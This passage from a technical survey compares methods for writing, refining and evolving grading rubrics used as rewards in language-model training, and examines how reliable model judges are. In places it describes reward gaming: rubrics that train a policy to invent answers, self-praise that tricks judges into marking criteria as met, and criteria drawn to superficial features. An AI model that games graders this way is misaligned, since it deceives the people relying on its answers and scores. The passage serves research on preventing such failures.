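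Pooling all five drafts without removing duplicates produced rubrics of about 103 criteria each and a correlation of 0.402. RRD, which uses both a filter and weights to counter redundancy, scored slightly lower in the same tests, at 0.393. Duplicates may help because a requirement that appears in four of five drafts probably matters, and the pooled rubric counts it four times. Tkachenko and colleagues also tried using language models to remove duplicates, but the models either deleted distinct criteria or left the duplicates in.

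### Rubricon against other methods

The comparison includes the generator that Lv and colleagues trained for research reports, with and without extra material, and a GPT-5.1 agent that could choose its own procedure. The last column shows RubricBench accuracy recalculated with half credit for each comparison that Tkachenko and colleagues dropped because the two scores were too close.

| Method | Correlation with experts | RubricBench accuracy (%) | Comparisons kept, of 3,441 | Accuracy with half credit (%) |
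|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubricon | 0.428 | 59.8 | 1,760 | 55.0 |
| RRD | 0.393 | 58.7 | 1,938 | 54.9 |
| Agent | 0.318 | 59.3 | 1,576 | 54.3 |
| Lv and colleagues, with context | 0.300 | 52.4 | 2,046 | 51.4 |
| Lv and colleagues, prompt only | 0.246 | 52.9 | 1,966 | 51.7 |
| OpenRubrics | 0.167 | 57.5 | 2,133 | 54.6 |

Rubricon had the highest correlation on each of the four benchmarks. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the average correlations of 0.428 and 0.393 correspond to agreement with the expert rubric on about 65% and 63% of pairs. These averages are imprecise because one benchmark has only 28 tasks but counts as much as HealthBench, which has 1,704. On HealthBench alone, the correlations were 0.388 and 0.365, each with a standard error of 0.009.

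On RubricBench, Rubricon leads the agent by 0.5 points, well within the standard error of 1.9. When dropped comparisons get half credit, four of the six methods score within one point of each other, all near 55%. Using more criteria or testing them better doesn't seem to help much on these pairs.

The training result is clearer. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, once with RRD's rubrics and once with Rubricon's, then scored both versions on 500 other prompts using the physicians' criteria. The model trained with Rubricon scored 0.739 and the one trained with RRD scored 0.708, a difference of 0.0315 (95% interval 0.021 to 0.043). Before training, the model scored about 0.613, so Rubricon improved it by roughly a third more than RRD did. Rubricon's advantage was 0.027 with GPT-5 mini as judge and 0.035 with Claude Sonnet 5, so it doesn't depend on the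 judge used in training. Both methods averaged 23.4 criteria on HealthBench, so rubric length can't explain the difference.

The interval reflects only variation among the test prompts, so another training run could give a different gap. The experiment also didn't include a model trained on a single draft, so it can't show how much adding and removing criteria contributed.

### When the weaker model is right

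RRD and Rubricon both assume that the stronger model's answer is usually the better one. Suppose someone planning the walking tour asks whether a museum's elevator is working today, and neither model can look it up. Four of the stronger model's five responses say the elevator is working and give directions to it, while the fifth says the model can't check. Two of the weaker model's three responses say the model can't check and suggest phoning the museum, and the third gives a made-up answer.

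| Criterion | Strong responses that pass | Weak responses that pass | Edge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says whether the elevator is working today | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 | +0.47 | kept |
| Says that it cannot check today's status | 1 of 5 | 2 of 3 | −0.47 | removed |

The remaining criterion gives full marks to an invented answer and none to an honest one, so a model trained on it would learn to invent answers. Testing more samples would only give a more precise estimate of the invented answer's undeserved advantage.

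Rubricon's check for shallow criteria could remove the honest criterion as well, because it is instructed to flag criteria that reward "I don't know". The instruction for turning defects into criteria includes a safeguard. If a fact is not in the prompt, derivable from it or common knowledge, the model must skip the criterion or reword it so that an answer that admits the gap also passes. But this rule covers only criteria from the two probing steps. All eight responses would also pass a reworded criterion, such as "says whether the elevator is working or that it cannot check", so it would penalize neither the honest answer nor the invented one.

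Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can fail where people prefer caution, brevity, stated uncertainty or a refusal. They suggest turning it off in such areas or checking against several strong models. Tkachenko and colleagues say that if the models are chosen suitably, the weaker one is unlikely to give the better answer. That is probably true of most prompts, but the exceptions are concentrated where honesty or restraint matters.

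A negative edge can also be a good reason to remove a criterion about certainty. In one of Rubricon's examples, a friend has eaten peanuts and is struggling to breathe. An added criterion penalized responses for stating with certainty that this was anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. It put a more hedged answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash ahead of one from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that named the condition outright. The physicians' rubric favored Claude's answer and had no criterion on diagnostic certainty. Removing this criterion and six others raised the correlation with the physicians' ranking from 0.420 to 0.925.

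However, there is little direct evidence for the edge. In Rubricon's two published examples, the edge accounts for 2 of the 11 removals and the check for shallow criteria for the other 9. The stage-by-stage results don't separate the two, and the RRD experiments vary the samples and the stopping rule but not the filter.

The edge is also noisy with so few samples. If both models pass a criterion half the time, its edge will fall below −0.10 in 38% of cases when calculated from five of the stronger model's responses and three of the weaker one's. Even if the stronger model passes 70% of the time and the weaker one 50%, Rubricon would wrongly remove the criterion about 18% of the time. More samples would reduce this problem, unlike the elevator problem.

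### Comparing attempts without assuming which is better

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that rechecks a rubric when attempts at a task differ, without ranking the models. In the paper's example, the task is to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in the numbers, so only the first will update when the data change. If the rubric scores both the same, the system adds a criterion about formulas.

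Like Liu and Wang, they would keep some criteria that every attempt passes, such as a requirement to leave the other sheets unchanged. RRD would try to split such a criterion.

Spreadsheets allow a more objective test, because a program can compare the cells with a reference solution. Hasanbeig and colleagues counted an output as wrong if fewer than 80% of the target cells matched. Across 259 tasks, their rubrics passed 29.5% of the wrong outputs and failed none of those the program accepted. Rubrics that the same model wrote without seeing a solution passed 42.6% of the wrong outputs and failed 2.6% of the accepted ones.

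Repairing the rubrics does not explain this advantage. The table gives the share of wrong outputs passed when a judge graded GPT-6 Astra's work on 242 tasks three times:

| Rubric | Wrong outputs passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Simple rubric, no solution seen | 47.3 |
| RubricCraft's first draft | 32.7 |
| Repaired using one model's attempts | 32.1 |
| Repaired using three models' attempts | 40.6 |

The first draft was already as good as the version repaired with one model's attempts, apparently because the draft's generator had more detailed instructions and saw how the reference solution differed from the original file.

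Repairs based on three models' attempts let through more outputs that were counted as wrong, but some of those outputs may have been right. AI reviewers examined 19 of these repairs and judged 11 improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. They also found that the reference solution was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks. In one kind of harmful repair, the new rubric accepted a mistake that all three models had made. Checking criteria against several strong models, as Shen and colleagues suggest, has the same weakness. If all the models make up the elevator's status, their agreement supports the wrong criterion.

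## Eliciting criteria from a model's own answers during training

A rubric written before training covers the faults that its author expected or that appeared in sample answers, but the policy can develop others later. Several recent methods therefore generate new criteria during training by comparing the policy's latest responses. These on-policy responses contain mistakes that a stronger model wouldn't make and that off-policy refinement would probably miss.

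### Comparing the policy with a control model

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, introduced an early method of this kind, OnlineRubrics, in October 2025. It starts from an existing rubric for each prompt and adds to it whenever the prompt comes up in training:

1. The current policy writes eight responses and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the model as it was before training or the policy from the previous step.
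2. A language model called the extractor reads one response from each, along with the existing rubric. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into criteria with positive weights. It does this for all eight pairs.
3. A further call to a language model merges criteria that repeat or largely overlap, which leaves about eight new ones.
4. The judge scores the policy's responses on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

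The extractor receives two responses but no indication of which is better. Its instructions are to propose criteria that separate helpful responses from ones that exploit the grading system, and to base each criterion on something in one of the two responses rather than on its own knowledge. If the existing rubric already covers the differences, the extractor returns an empty list.

Rezaei and colleagues illustrate the idea with the question of how to test for carbon dioxide in a reaction. The rubric has one criterion, with a weight of 9, which requires the response to mention limewater turning milky. Two answers mention this and explain that calcium carbonate forms. The first adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the second that calcium carbonate is slightly soluble in acidic conditions. Both score 9/9, although Rezaei and colleagues consider the first addition useful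 and the second irrelevant. An extractor that made the same distinction might add a criterion, with a weight of 3, requiring the response to say that the test is specific to carbon dioxide. The first answer would then score 12/12 and the second 9/12.

The statement that the extractor would reward is false, since sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky. The new criterion would break the tie and train the policy to repeat the error. None of the four steps would detect the error, because none compares the new criterion with a label, an expert's rubric or a source of facts.

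### What a missing criterion can cost

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum over a complete set of criteria, of which the rubric contains only some. Let g_U be the gradient (the direction and size of the change to the policy's parameters) under the true reward, and g_R the gradient under the incomplete rubric. Then

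$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert\ \le\ C\sum_{k\ \text{missing}}|w_k|,\qquad C=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\rVert^2}$$

The error in the update is at most C times the total weight of the missing criteria, where the constant C depends on the policy but not on the rubric.

Suppose the complete rubric for the limewater question has four criteria, with weights of 9, 5, 3 and 1, and the starting rubric has only the first. The missing weight is 5 + 3 + 1 = 9, so the error is at most 9C. Adding the criterion of weight 5 lowers this limit to 4C, and then adding the criterion of weight 3 lowers it to C.

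This calculation assumes that each added criterion belongs to the true set and has its true weight. If the extractor instead adds a false criterion of weight 3, the limit rises to 12C by the same argument. If it finds the criterion of weight 5 but gives it a weight of 8, the limit falls only to 7C. The bound is therefore a good reason to add correct criteria, but it can't establish that the extractor's criteria are correct.

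The limit can also be far above the actual error. The proof depends on how much the missing points vary between responses, so a missing criterion that every response passes causes no error, whatever its weight. Rezaei and colleagues also don't divide by the rubric's total weight. On general prompts, about eight new criteria nearly double an average list of ten, so the original criteria count for much less.

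### Pairs against single responses

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 1,500 general prompts and on 1,864 expert prompts in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. All the prompts had human-written rubrics. OpenAI's o3-mini was the extractor, and GPT-4.1-mini was the judge. In the table, the two "rubric" columns give scores on new prompts with human-written criteria. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. The results for expert rubrics, GPQA and GSM8K come from the models trained on expert prompts.

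| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | General rubrics | Expert rubrics | GPQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 55.4 | 33.6 | 34.7 | 79.2 |
| Synthetic | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 58.8 | 37.1 | 36.6 | 79.2 |
| Human-written | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 61.0 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 79.9 |
| Human + one fixed list for all prompts | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 59.4 | 39.7 | 36.6 | 80.1 |
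| Human + single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 62.9 | 40.9 | 33.6 | 78.3 |
| Human + pairs, initial model as control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 62.7 | 41.4 | 37.6 | 80.0 |
| Human + pairs, previous step as control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 63.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 80.5 |

Criteria drawn from pairs of responses raised the AlpacaEval win rate over human-written rubrics alone by 7.6 points in one variant and 8.6 in the other. After correction for length, the gains were 3.5 and 2.4 points, respectively. The paper's text attributes the 55.0% win rate and the 31.5% length-corrected win rate to the same variant, but they belong to different ones. A fixed list of general requirements, which requires no comparisons during training, reached 30.3% after the correction, almost as high as one of the two variants.

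Elsewhere, criteria from the pairs added little. On new prompts with human-written rubrics, they performed within 0.6 points of criteria from single responses. On GSM8K, they gained 0.1 or 0.6 points over human-written rubrics. On GPQA, they gained 1.4 or 1.9 points, but the test has only 198 questions, so this is three or four more correct answers.

In the single-response comparison, the extractor read responses only from the initial model, not from the current policy. Some of the advantage on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard may therefore come from seeing the policy's latest responses rather than from seeing two responses together. All the runs with added criteria also started from human-written rubrics, so they don't show whether OnlineRubrics can repair a weak generated rubric.

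Two other teams have since compared OnlineRubrics with fixed rubrics, using it as a baseline for their own methods. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, Chengsheng Zhang, Wenshen Xu and colleagues (2026) averaged scores across seven medical, scientific and psychological benchmarks. OnlineRubrics beat fixed rubrics by 0.1 points with Qwen3-4B, 1.4 with Qwen3-8B and 1.3 with Gemma 3 4B. OnlineRubrics did much worse in *EvoRubrics*, by Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026). On HealthBench-Hard, their Qwen3-4B scored 22.5 before training, 27.8 after training with fixed rubrics and only 8.0 after training with OnlineRubrics. Qwen3-8B scored 38.3 with fixed rubrics and 37.7 with OnlineRubrics.

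The low figure probably reflects a training run that went wrong. Chengsheng Zhang and colleagues used the same 4-billion-parameter model, benchmark and judge model, with nearly the same score before training, and OnlineRubrics reached 37.8. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and had first fine-tuned the model on another model's answers. Still, the difference shows how much this kind of method's results can depend on the rest of the training setup.

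### Keeping the criteria with the most spread

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web and scientific papers and writes long reports with citations. Before training, a generator uses search results to write a rubric for each question, and these criteria apply throughout training. At each training step, the generator reads a whole group of the agent's attempts, including what the agent found in its searches, and proposes one to five more criteria that reward a strength or penalize a fault.

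After each update, the method measures the standard deviation of the scores on every added criterion. It deletes the criteria whose scores don't vary and keeps a limited number of those whose scores vary most. When the model was trained on the initial rubrics alone, its average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on.

In a small experiment, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B repeatedly on one request, for a survey paper about language models that look up documents before answering. The starting rubric required only that the response mention the first paper to propose the technique. During training, some responses unexpectedly included irrelevant Python code. Nothing in the fixed rubric discouraged this, but the evolving rubric gained a criterion that penalized irrelevant code, and the share of responses with code fell. Because the starting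 rubric was deliberately thin, the experiment shows that the mechanism works but not how often an ordinary rubric would miss such a fault.

Ranking criteria by spread can discard useful ones. With yes-or-no verdicts on eight responses, a criterion that half of them pass has a standard deviation of 0.50, while one that only a single response fails has a standard deviation of 0.33. If there isn't room for every criterion, the method therefore drops one for a rare but serious fault before one for a trivial feature that half the responses share. And once a group contains no code, the criterion against code has zero spread and the method deletes it, so the generator has to produce it again if the fault returns.

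### Rewarding the generator for spread

In OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu, the model that writes the criteria doesn't learn from the results. Ding and colleagues train it alongside the policy in EvoRubrics, which they released in June 2026 (it is unrelated to the similarly named EvoRubric of Guan and colleagues). The policy and the generator are the same base model with two different sets of small added weights. At each step, the policy writes several answers and the generator writes several rubrics from the prompt. A judge then scores every answer with every rubric. The policy's reward for an answer is its average score across the rubrics. The generator's reward for a rubric is the average of four parts:

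- **Discrimination** is the standard deviation of the scores that the rubric gives to the answers.
- **Diversity** is higher when the criteria differ from one another in meaning.
- **Alignment** is a judge's rating of how similar the rubric is to a fixed one, in this case the physicians' rubric from HealthBench.
- **Constructiveness** is the average improvement on the fixed rubric when the policy revises its answers with the generated one.

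Without the last two parts, the generator could earn its reward by inventing differences that don't matter. Chengsheng Zhang and colleagues warn that new criteria may come to depend on superficial features such as length or format. Ding and colleagues address this risk by anchoring the generated rubrics to the fixed ones.

However, because the generator's reward is an average, a large enough increase in spread can outweigh some loss of alignment. For example, if adding trivial criteria raises the standard deviation of the scores from 0.10 to 0.40, lowers the similarity rating from 8 out of 10 to 6, and changes nothing else, the reward rises by (0.30 − 0.20)/4 = 0.025. Training would then favor the trivial criteria.

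Ding and colleagues tested what the anchor contributes by training a version without it. This version drops the alignment reward and measures constructiveness with the generated rubric itself. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. HealthBench-Hard resembles the training data, RaR-Medicine consists of other medical questions, and the last two benchmarks test constraint following and general conversation.

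| Training | HealthBench-Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 7.82 |
| Fixed physicians' rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 | 6.04 |
| EvoRubrics with the anchor | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 | 7.74 |
| EvoRubrics without the anchor | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 6.55 |

With a 4-billion-parameter model, EvoRubrics beat fixed rubrics by 8.9 points on HealthBench-Hard. With the larger Qwen3-8B, it beat them by 3.9 points. Without the anchor, the smaller model kept about 70% of its 8.9-point gain. This suggests that its rubrics didn't mainly reward pointless differences, since doing so should hardly have raised scores on the physicians' criteria.

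On the other three benchmarks, the version without the anchor did much worse than the original model. Training with the physicians' own rubrics reduced performance about as much, so a likelier explanation than arbitrary generated criteria is that both models became too specialized in the kind of answer HealthBench rewards. It is less clear why an anchor to the same physicians' rubrics should prevent this.

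Part of the explanation may be that the fixed rubrics were a weak baseline. When Ding and colleagues used the generator without training it in another test, FollowBench accuracy was at least 45%, compared with 32.5% with the physicians' rubrics and 53.9% with the full method. So more than half of the advantage there doesn't depend on training the generator. It may come from averaging several rubrics for each prompt, or from criteria that are easier for the same base model to satisfy.

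RubricBench tests the criteria more directly, by checking whether they pick the better of two responses. Rubrics from the trained 4-billion-parameter generator were right on 51.9% of pairs, compared with 51.0% for the version without the anchor and 48.9% for the untrained model. With 8 billion parameters, training raised accuracy from 50.0% to 52.4%. All these figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The pairs are hard and few are medical, so accuracy on them is a poor measure of the rubrics' value in the training run. But the results give no sign that rewarding spread, with or without the anchor, teaches a generator to recognize better answers in general.

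The anchor also works against the purpose of writing criteria during training. A rubric written beforehand has no criterion against Python code, so adding one during training would tend to lower the similarity rating even though it would improve the rubric.

### Replacing only the saturated criteria

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) changes as little of the rubric as possible. It replaces only saturated criteria, which here means those that earn every response in the group full credit, so the policy loses no current training signal. A criterion that every response fails gives no signal either, but RARE keeps it because it may mark a requirement the policy hasn't yet learned.

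When a group has saturated criteria, a generator replaces up to three of them. It looks for differences between the current responses that the remaining criteria don't capture. The judge scores the same responses on the replacements, the other scores stay the same, and the policy learns from the new totals. The revised rubric applies the next time the prompt comes up.

Tian and colleagues tested this on video scripts. In one case, the original criterion was whether a script included the elements the user had requested, and all eight scripts got full credit. The replacement criterion was whether the story explained its mystery, which captured a real difference in quality that the original had missed. One script's ending accounted for the earlier clues, so it kept full credit. Another revealed that the ghost was a fear of failure but left the supernatural events unexplained, and it scored zero.

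GPT-5.4 wrote the rubrics and their replacements, and also scored the finished scripts on twelve fixed measures of quality. The figures are averages over three types of video and four training runs with Qwen3-4B-Instruct:

| Rubrics | Score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 63.7 |
| Fixed, one per prompt | 72.0 |
| Fixed, one shared by all prompts for a type of video | 72.8 |
| Adapted version of DR Tulu's method | 70.4 |
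| RARE, replacements that reward strengths | 74.0 |
| RARE, replacements that penalize flaws | 75.8 |

RARE gained 3.8 points over the fixed rubrics it started from, and 3.0 over the better of the two fixed versions. Replacement criteria about flaws restored some spread most often, in 78% of cases, compared with 68% for those about strengths. Tian and colleagues suggest that a criterion about a flaw lets the policy correct it in any way, whereas one about a strength may favor a particular kind of script.

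The best evidence against the worry about invented differences comes from human judgments. Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method produced each script. They preferred RARE in 38 pairs and fixed rubrics in 13, and the other nine were ties or unresolved. Counting ties as half a win, RARE's share of wins is 70.8% (95% interval 60.0% to 80.8%). The students were not screenwriters and the sample is small, but if the replacements had rewarded trivia, readers would have had no reason to prefer RARE's scripts. On two other tasks, the gains over fixed rubrics were modest, from 4.15 to 4.26 on BiGGen Bench's five-point scale and from 8.26 to 8.34 on WritingBench's ten-point scale.

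The adapted version of DR Tulu's method, by contrast, scored below both fixed baselines. Shao and colleagues had found that evolving rubrics helped, but their agent kept finding new facts through search, and the script task doesn't provide any. Methods also commonly do worse when researchers with a competing method run them.

Saturation can return quickly. Tian and colleagues followed 846 replacement criteria about flaws. All of these had separated the scripts at first and were still in use in the second pass through the data, but by then 24.5% were saturated. The figure for replacement criteria about strengths was 34.1%.

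Replacing a criterion also creates the risk that the model may stop meeting the old requirement. Liu and Wang avoid this by keeping basic requirements, such as the one about stairs, even when every response meets them. Tian and colleagues report that later scripts still largely met the earlier requirements, but they trained for only two passes. Each replacement also keeps the maximum score of the criterion it replaces, so if the criterion about stairs is worth 5 points, a replacement about a minor repetition in the text is also worth 5.

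Chengsheng Zhang and colleagues avoid some of this by rewriting a saturated criterion to require more of the same thing. For example, "avoids stairs" might become "says how to reach each stop without stairs". If the policy fails a criterion every time, even with the rubric in the prompt, they loosen it so that partial progress earns credit. With Qwen3-8B, removing this step from their full system lowered its HealthBench-Hard score from 46.9 to 43.1 and its LLMEval-Med score from 52.8 to 51.0. But adding the step alone to training with fixed rubrics raised the HealthBench-Hard score from 41.9 to 46.3 and lowered the LLMEval-Med score from 49.9 to 48.7. Keeping each criterion's original intent limits drift, but it also prevents the rubric from gaining a criterion about an entirely new fault.

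### Finding out whether the rubric or the policy is at fault

Chen and colleagues try to separate groups whose scores are equal because the rubric misses real differences from groups whose responses hardly differ. Their method, RACE, also dates from October 2026. It sorts every group of responses into one of three classes:

| Scores | Responses | What RACE does |
|---|---|---|
| Differ enough | Any | Updates the policy |
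| Nearly equal | Similar in wording and meaning | Skips the group |
| Nearly equal | Different in wording or meaning | Skips the group and stores two responses for training the generator |

RACE measures similarity by counting repeated three-word sequences and comparing vectors that represent each response's meaning. When too many groups have high scores with little spread, it stops training the policy and trains the generator on the stored pairs. It resumes training the policy when the generator stops improving.

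The weak point is how RACE decides which stored response is better. It takes the one that scored highest under the old rubric and the one that scored lowest, although it stored them because that rubric could barely tell the group apart. If m_old is the old difference in score and m the difference under a new rubric, the generator's reward is

$$\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

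where "clip" limits the value to between −1 and 1. Say the old rubric gave two walking tours 0.82 and 0.80. A new rubric that favors the first by 0.05 earns the full reward of 1, and one that favors the second by 0.05 earns −1. If the second tour is really better, the generator learns to widen a mistake. If the two scores were exactly equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule makes the choice.

The results suggest that the old order is right often enough to be useful, or that the generator benefits in some other way. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 500 policy updates with each method and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge. RACE scored 73.0, compared with 70.1 for fixed rubrics from the same model, 71.0 for those from the stronger GPT-4.1, 71.1 for those from Shen and colleagues' recursive decomposition, and 71.3 for alternating on a fixed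 schedule. These benchmarks mostly have known correct answers, so a policy can't do well on them just by pleasing a judge.

RACE's rubrics were also better at picking the preferred response, averaging 65.7% on RewardBench 2 with GPT-5.4 as judge, compared with 63.4% for the fixed schedule. With the small judge used in training, RACE scored 49.2% and the fixed schedule 46.0%. RACE's score with the small judge fell to 47.9% when the generator trained on randomly chosen examples instead of the stored failures. During training, the share of criteria that named a concrete expected value rose from 10% to 18%, so the generator may have improved partly by writing more specific criteria, regardless of which response they were supposed to favor.

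Over the whole run, every response still received the same score in 24.5% of RACE's groups, usually because they all scored highly. This share did not rise late in training, whereas it had with the fixed schedule.

### New faults, but few excellent answers

On-policy responses are most useful for finding faults that the policy commits some of the time. If a fault appears in one response out of four, a group of eight has a 90% chance of including it, and most groups will also include responses without it, so the extractor can compare the two. Besides stray code, Rezaei and colleagues mention responses that contain self-praise, such as a claim that the advice that follows is the most relevant. An earlier study found that such phrases led a judge to wrongly mark the relevance criterion as met.

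A fault that every response shares is harder to correct. If all eight tours double back, comparing them with one another won't reveal the fault. Comparing them with the initial model's responses can reveal a fault the policy picked up during training, which is the main reason to prefer the initial model as the control. But if all eight responses then fail the new criterion, their scores remain equal and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. That may be why the two choices of control gave such similar results.

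The same limits apply more strongly to criteria that describe excellent responses. If only one response in a hundred has some valuable quality, a set of 16 responses from two versions of the policy will include it about 15% of the time. Otherwise, the OnlineRubrics extractor can't propose the criterion, because its instructions forbid criteria that aren't based on the responses. *Chasing the Tail*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, used stronger models' answers to show the generator such qualities.

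A criterion drawn from a stronger model's answer doesn't immediately help the policy. If one in a hundred of the policy's responses passes it, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain a passing response, and in the rest the criterion doesn't distinguish between responses. Criteria drawn from the policy's own answers usually do distinguish between its current responses, because they are based on them. On-policy responses therefore seem better suited to correcting what the policy does now, and off-policy responses to describing what it should eventually do.

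An agent that searches for information is a partial exception, because its attempts can contain facts missing from the generator's memory. Shao and colleagues used a model with web access to check criteria written for their search agent, DR Tulu. Of the criteria written from the agent's attempts, 52% stated a specific fact, compared with 22% of those written from the generator's memory alone. Among the facts it could check, the model rated 100% as correct in the first group and 94% in the second. Training also worked without a much stronger generator. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score on four benchmarks by 4.4 points when Qwen3-8B, the model the agent started from, was both generator and judge, and by 5.7 points with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini in those roles.

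OnlineRubrics could in principle draw on both sources by using a stronger model as the control, but Rezaei and colleagues tested only earlier versions of the policy in that role.

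## Whether judges and generators agree with one another

Two judges may disagree about whether a response meets a criterion, and the same judge may change its verdict when asked again. Reliability is how far separate gradings of the same response agree. A criterion can be reliable without telling good responses from bad. Every judge will agree on whether a walking tour "has three headings", but that is weak evidence of the tour's quality. "The pace would suit most older people" is closer to what matters, but two careful judges could disagree about it. *RIFT*, a taxonomy of eight ways rubrics fail, also separates failures of reliability from failures of validity, in which a rubric measures the wrong thing.

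The simplest measure of reliability is the share of verdicts on which two judges agree. But judges that pass almost everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if each judge kept its own pass rate but gave its verdicts at random. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Suppose judges A and B grade 100 tours on two criteria:

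| Criterion | Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Both fail | p_o | p_e | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops follow a sensible order | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Route avoids stairs | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

The judges agree on 80 tours each time, but kappa is lower for stairs because most tours pass. A low kappa can therefore come from a criterion that most responses meet as well as from careless judges. If two judges each err independently 5% of the time, their kappa is 0.81 on a criterion that half of the responses meet and 0.45 on one that 95% meet.

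Another measure, AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a judge gives a higher score to a response that people say meets a criterion than to one they say doesn't, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. If the judge only answers yes or no, AUC is the average of its accuracy on met and unmet criteria.

### Judges compared with people

For RubricHub, Li and colleagues compared the verdicts of people and models on 940 criteria. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.58 for a judge with 7 billion parameters and 0.74 for one with 30 billion. Beyond that, size seemed to make little difference to agreement, with kappas between 0.74 and 0.80 for judges with up to 235 billion parameters. Larger judges still gave better results when they supplied the rewards for training. The trained model scored 60.3 on HealthBench with the 7-billion-parameter judge, 62.3 with the 30-billion one,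 and about 66 with either of two larger ones. Judges with similar kappas can evidently differ in how well they train a model, perhaps because a policy produces more borderline responses than the 940 criteria covered. Judges are also less accurate on criteria that describe faults, and Li and colleagues think this is why adding penalties made their rubrics work less well.

Rezaei and colleagues tested several judges before choosing one for OnlineRubrics. People checked two to six responses to each of 500 general and 500 expert prompts against human-written criteria. Against these human verdicts, the AUC averaged across the judges was 0.811 on the general prompts and 0.768 on the expert ones. For yes-or-no verdicts, this means error rates of about 19% and 23%, where each figure is the average of the error rate on met criteria and the error rate on unmet ones. Rezaei and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini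 as a compromise between accuracy and cost.

People also disagree with one another. In *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) judged whether financial reports met model-written criteria. Across 4,052 report-criterion pairs, a model and an analyst agreed 84.8% of the time on average (kappa 0.69), while two analysts agreed 81.1% (kappa 0.62).

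The real difference may be smaller. All three analysts agreed on 3,112 of the 4,052 items. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three possible pairs still agrees, so the analysts' average agreement should be 84.5%, not 81.1%. By the same reasoning, agreement between models and analysts should be 85–87%. Missing verdicts might explain the discrepancy. The models still agree with the analysts slightly more often than the analysts agree with one another, but that could be just because an analyst reading a long report makes occasional slips that nobody else makes.

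The analysts were more likely to disagree when the models did, splitting 60% of the time, compared with 17% when the models were unanimous. When both panels were unanimous, they gave the same verdict on 98.7% of items. The analysts judged whether reports met the criteria, but did not assess whether the criteria were worth having.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Agreement among judges is weaker evidence when the judges share the same biases. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave identical criteria to three inexpensive language models and to two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing out any reasoning. The test used 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion from seven benchmarks with human labels. Most of the criteria ask for a rating on a scale, so the table uses a version of kappa that penalizes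 large disagreements more than small ones. It shows average agreement for the three language models and Jev, one of the decision models:

| Texts | Judge with judge | Judge with human label | One rater with the other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single dialogue turns (FED) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues (FED) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistants' replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
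| Long answers to questions (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies in topical chat (USR) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies in personal chat (USR) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets. Noisy labels would produce the same pattern, and on four of the six sets with several raters, the judges matched the labels better than an individual rater matched the other raters. But noise can't easily explain why the judges made the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch examined Jev's 84 most confident errors on these sets. The three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent.

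Part of the cause is that the judges are all stricter than the raters. Raters put 36% of the essay ratings in the top two levels, while none of these judges put more than about 4% there. The raters may have followed conventions that the criteria don't mention, or the judges may have learned the same habits in training. Adding more judges doesn't remove a bias they all share, and a vote among several judges never did significantly better than the most accurate judge alone. On yes-or-no criteria from HealthBench, the three language models matched the physicians' majority verdict between 70% and 80% of the time.

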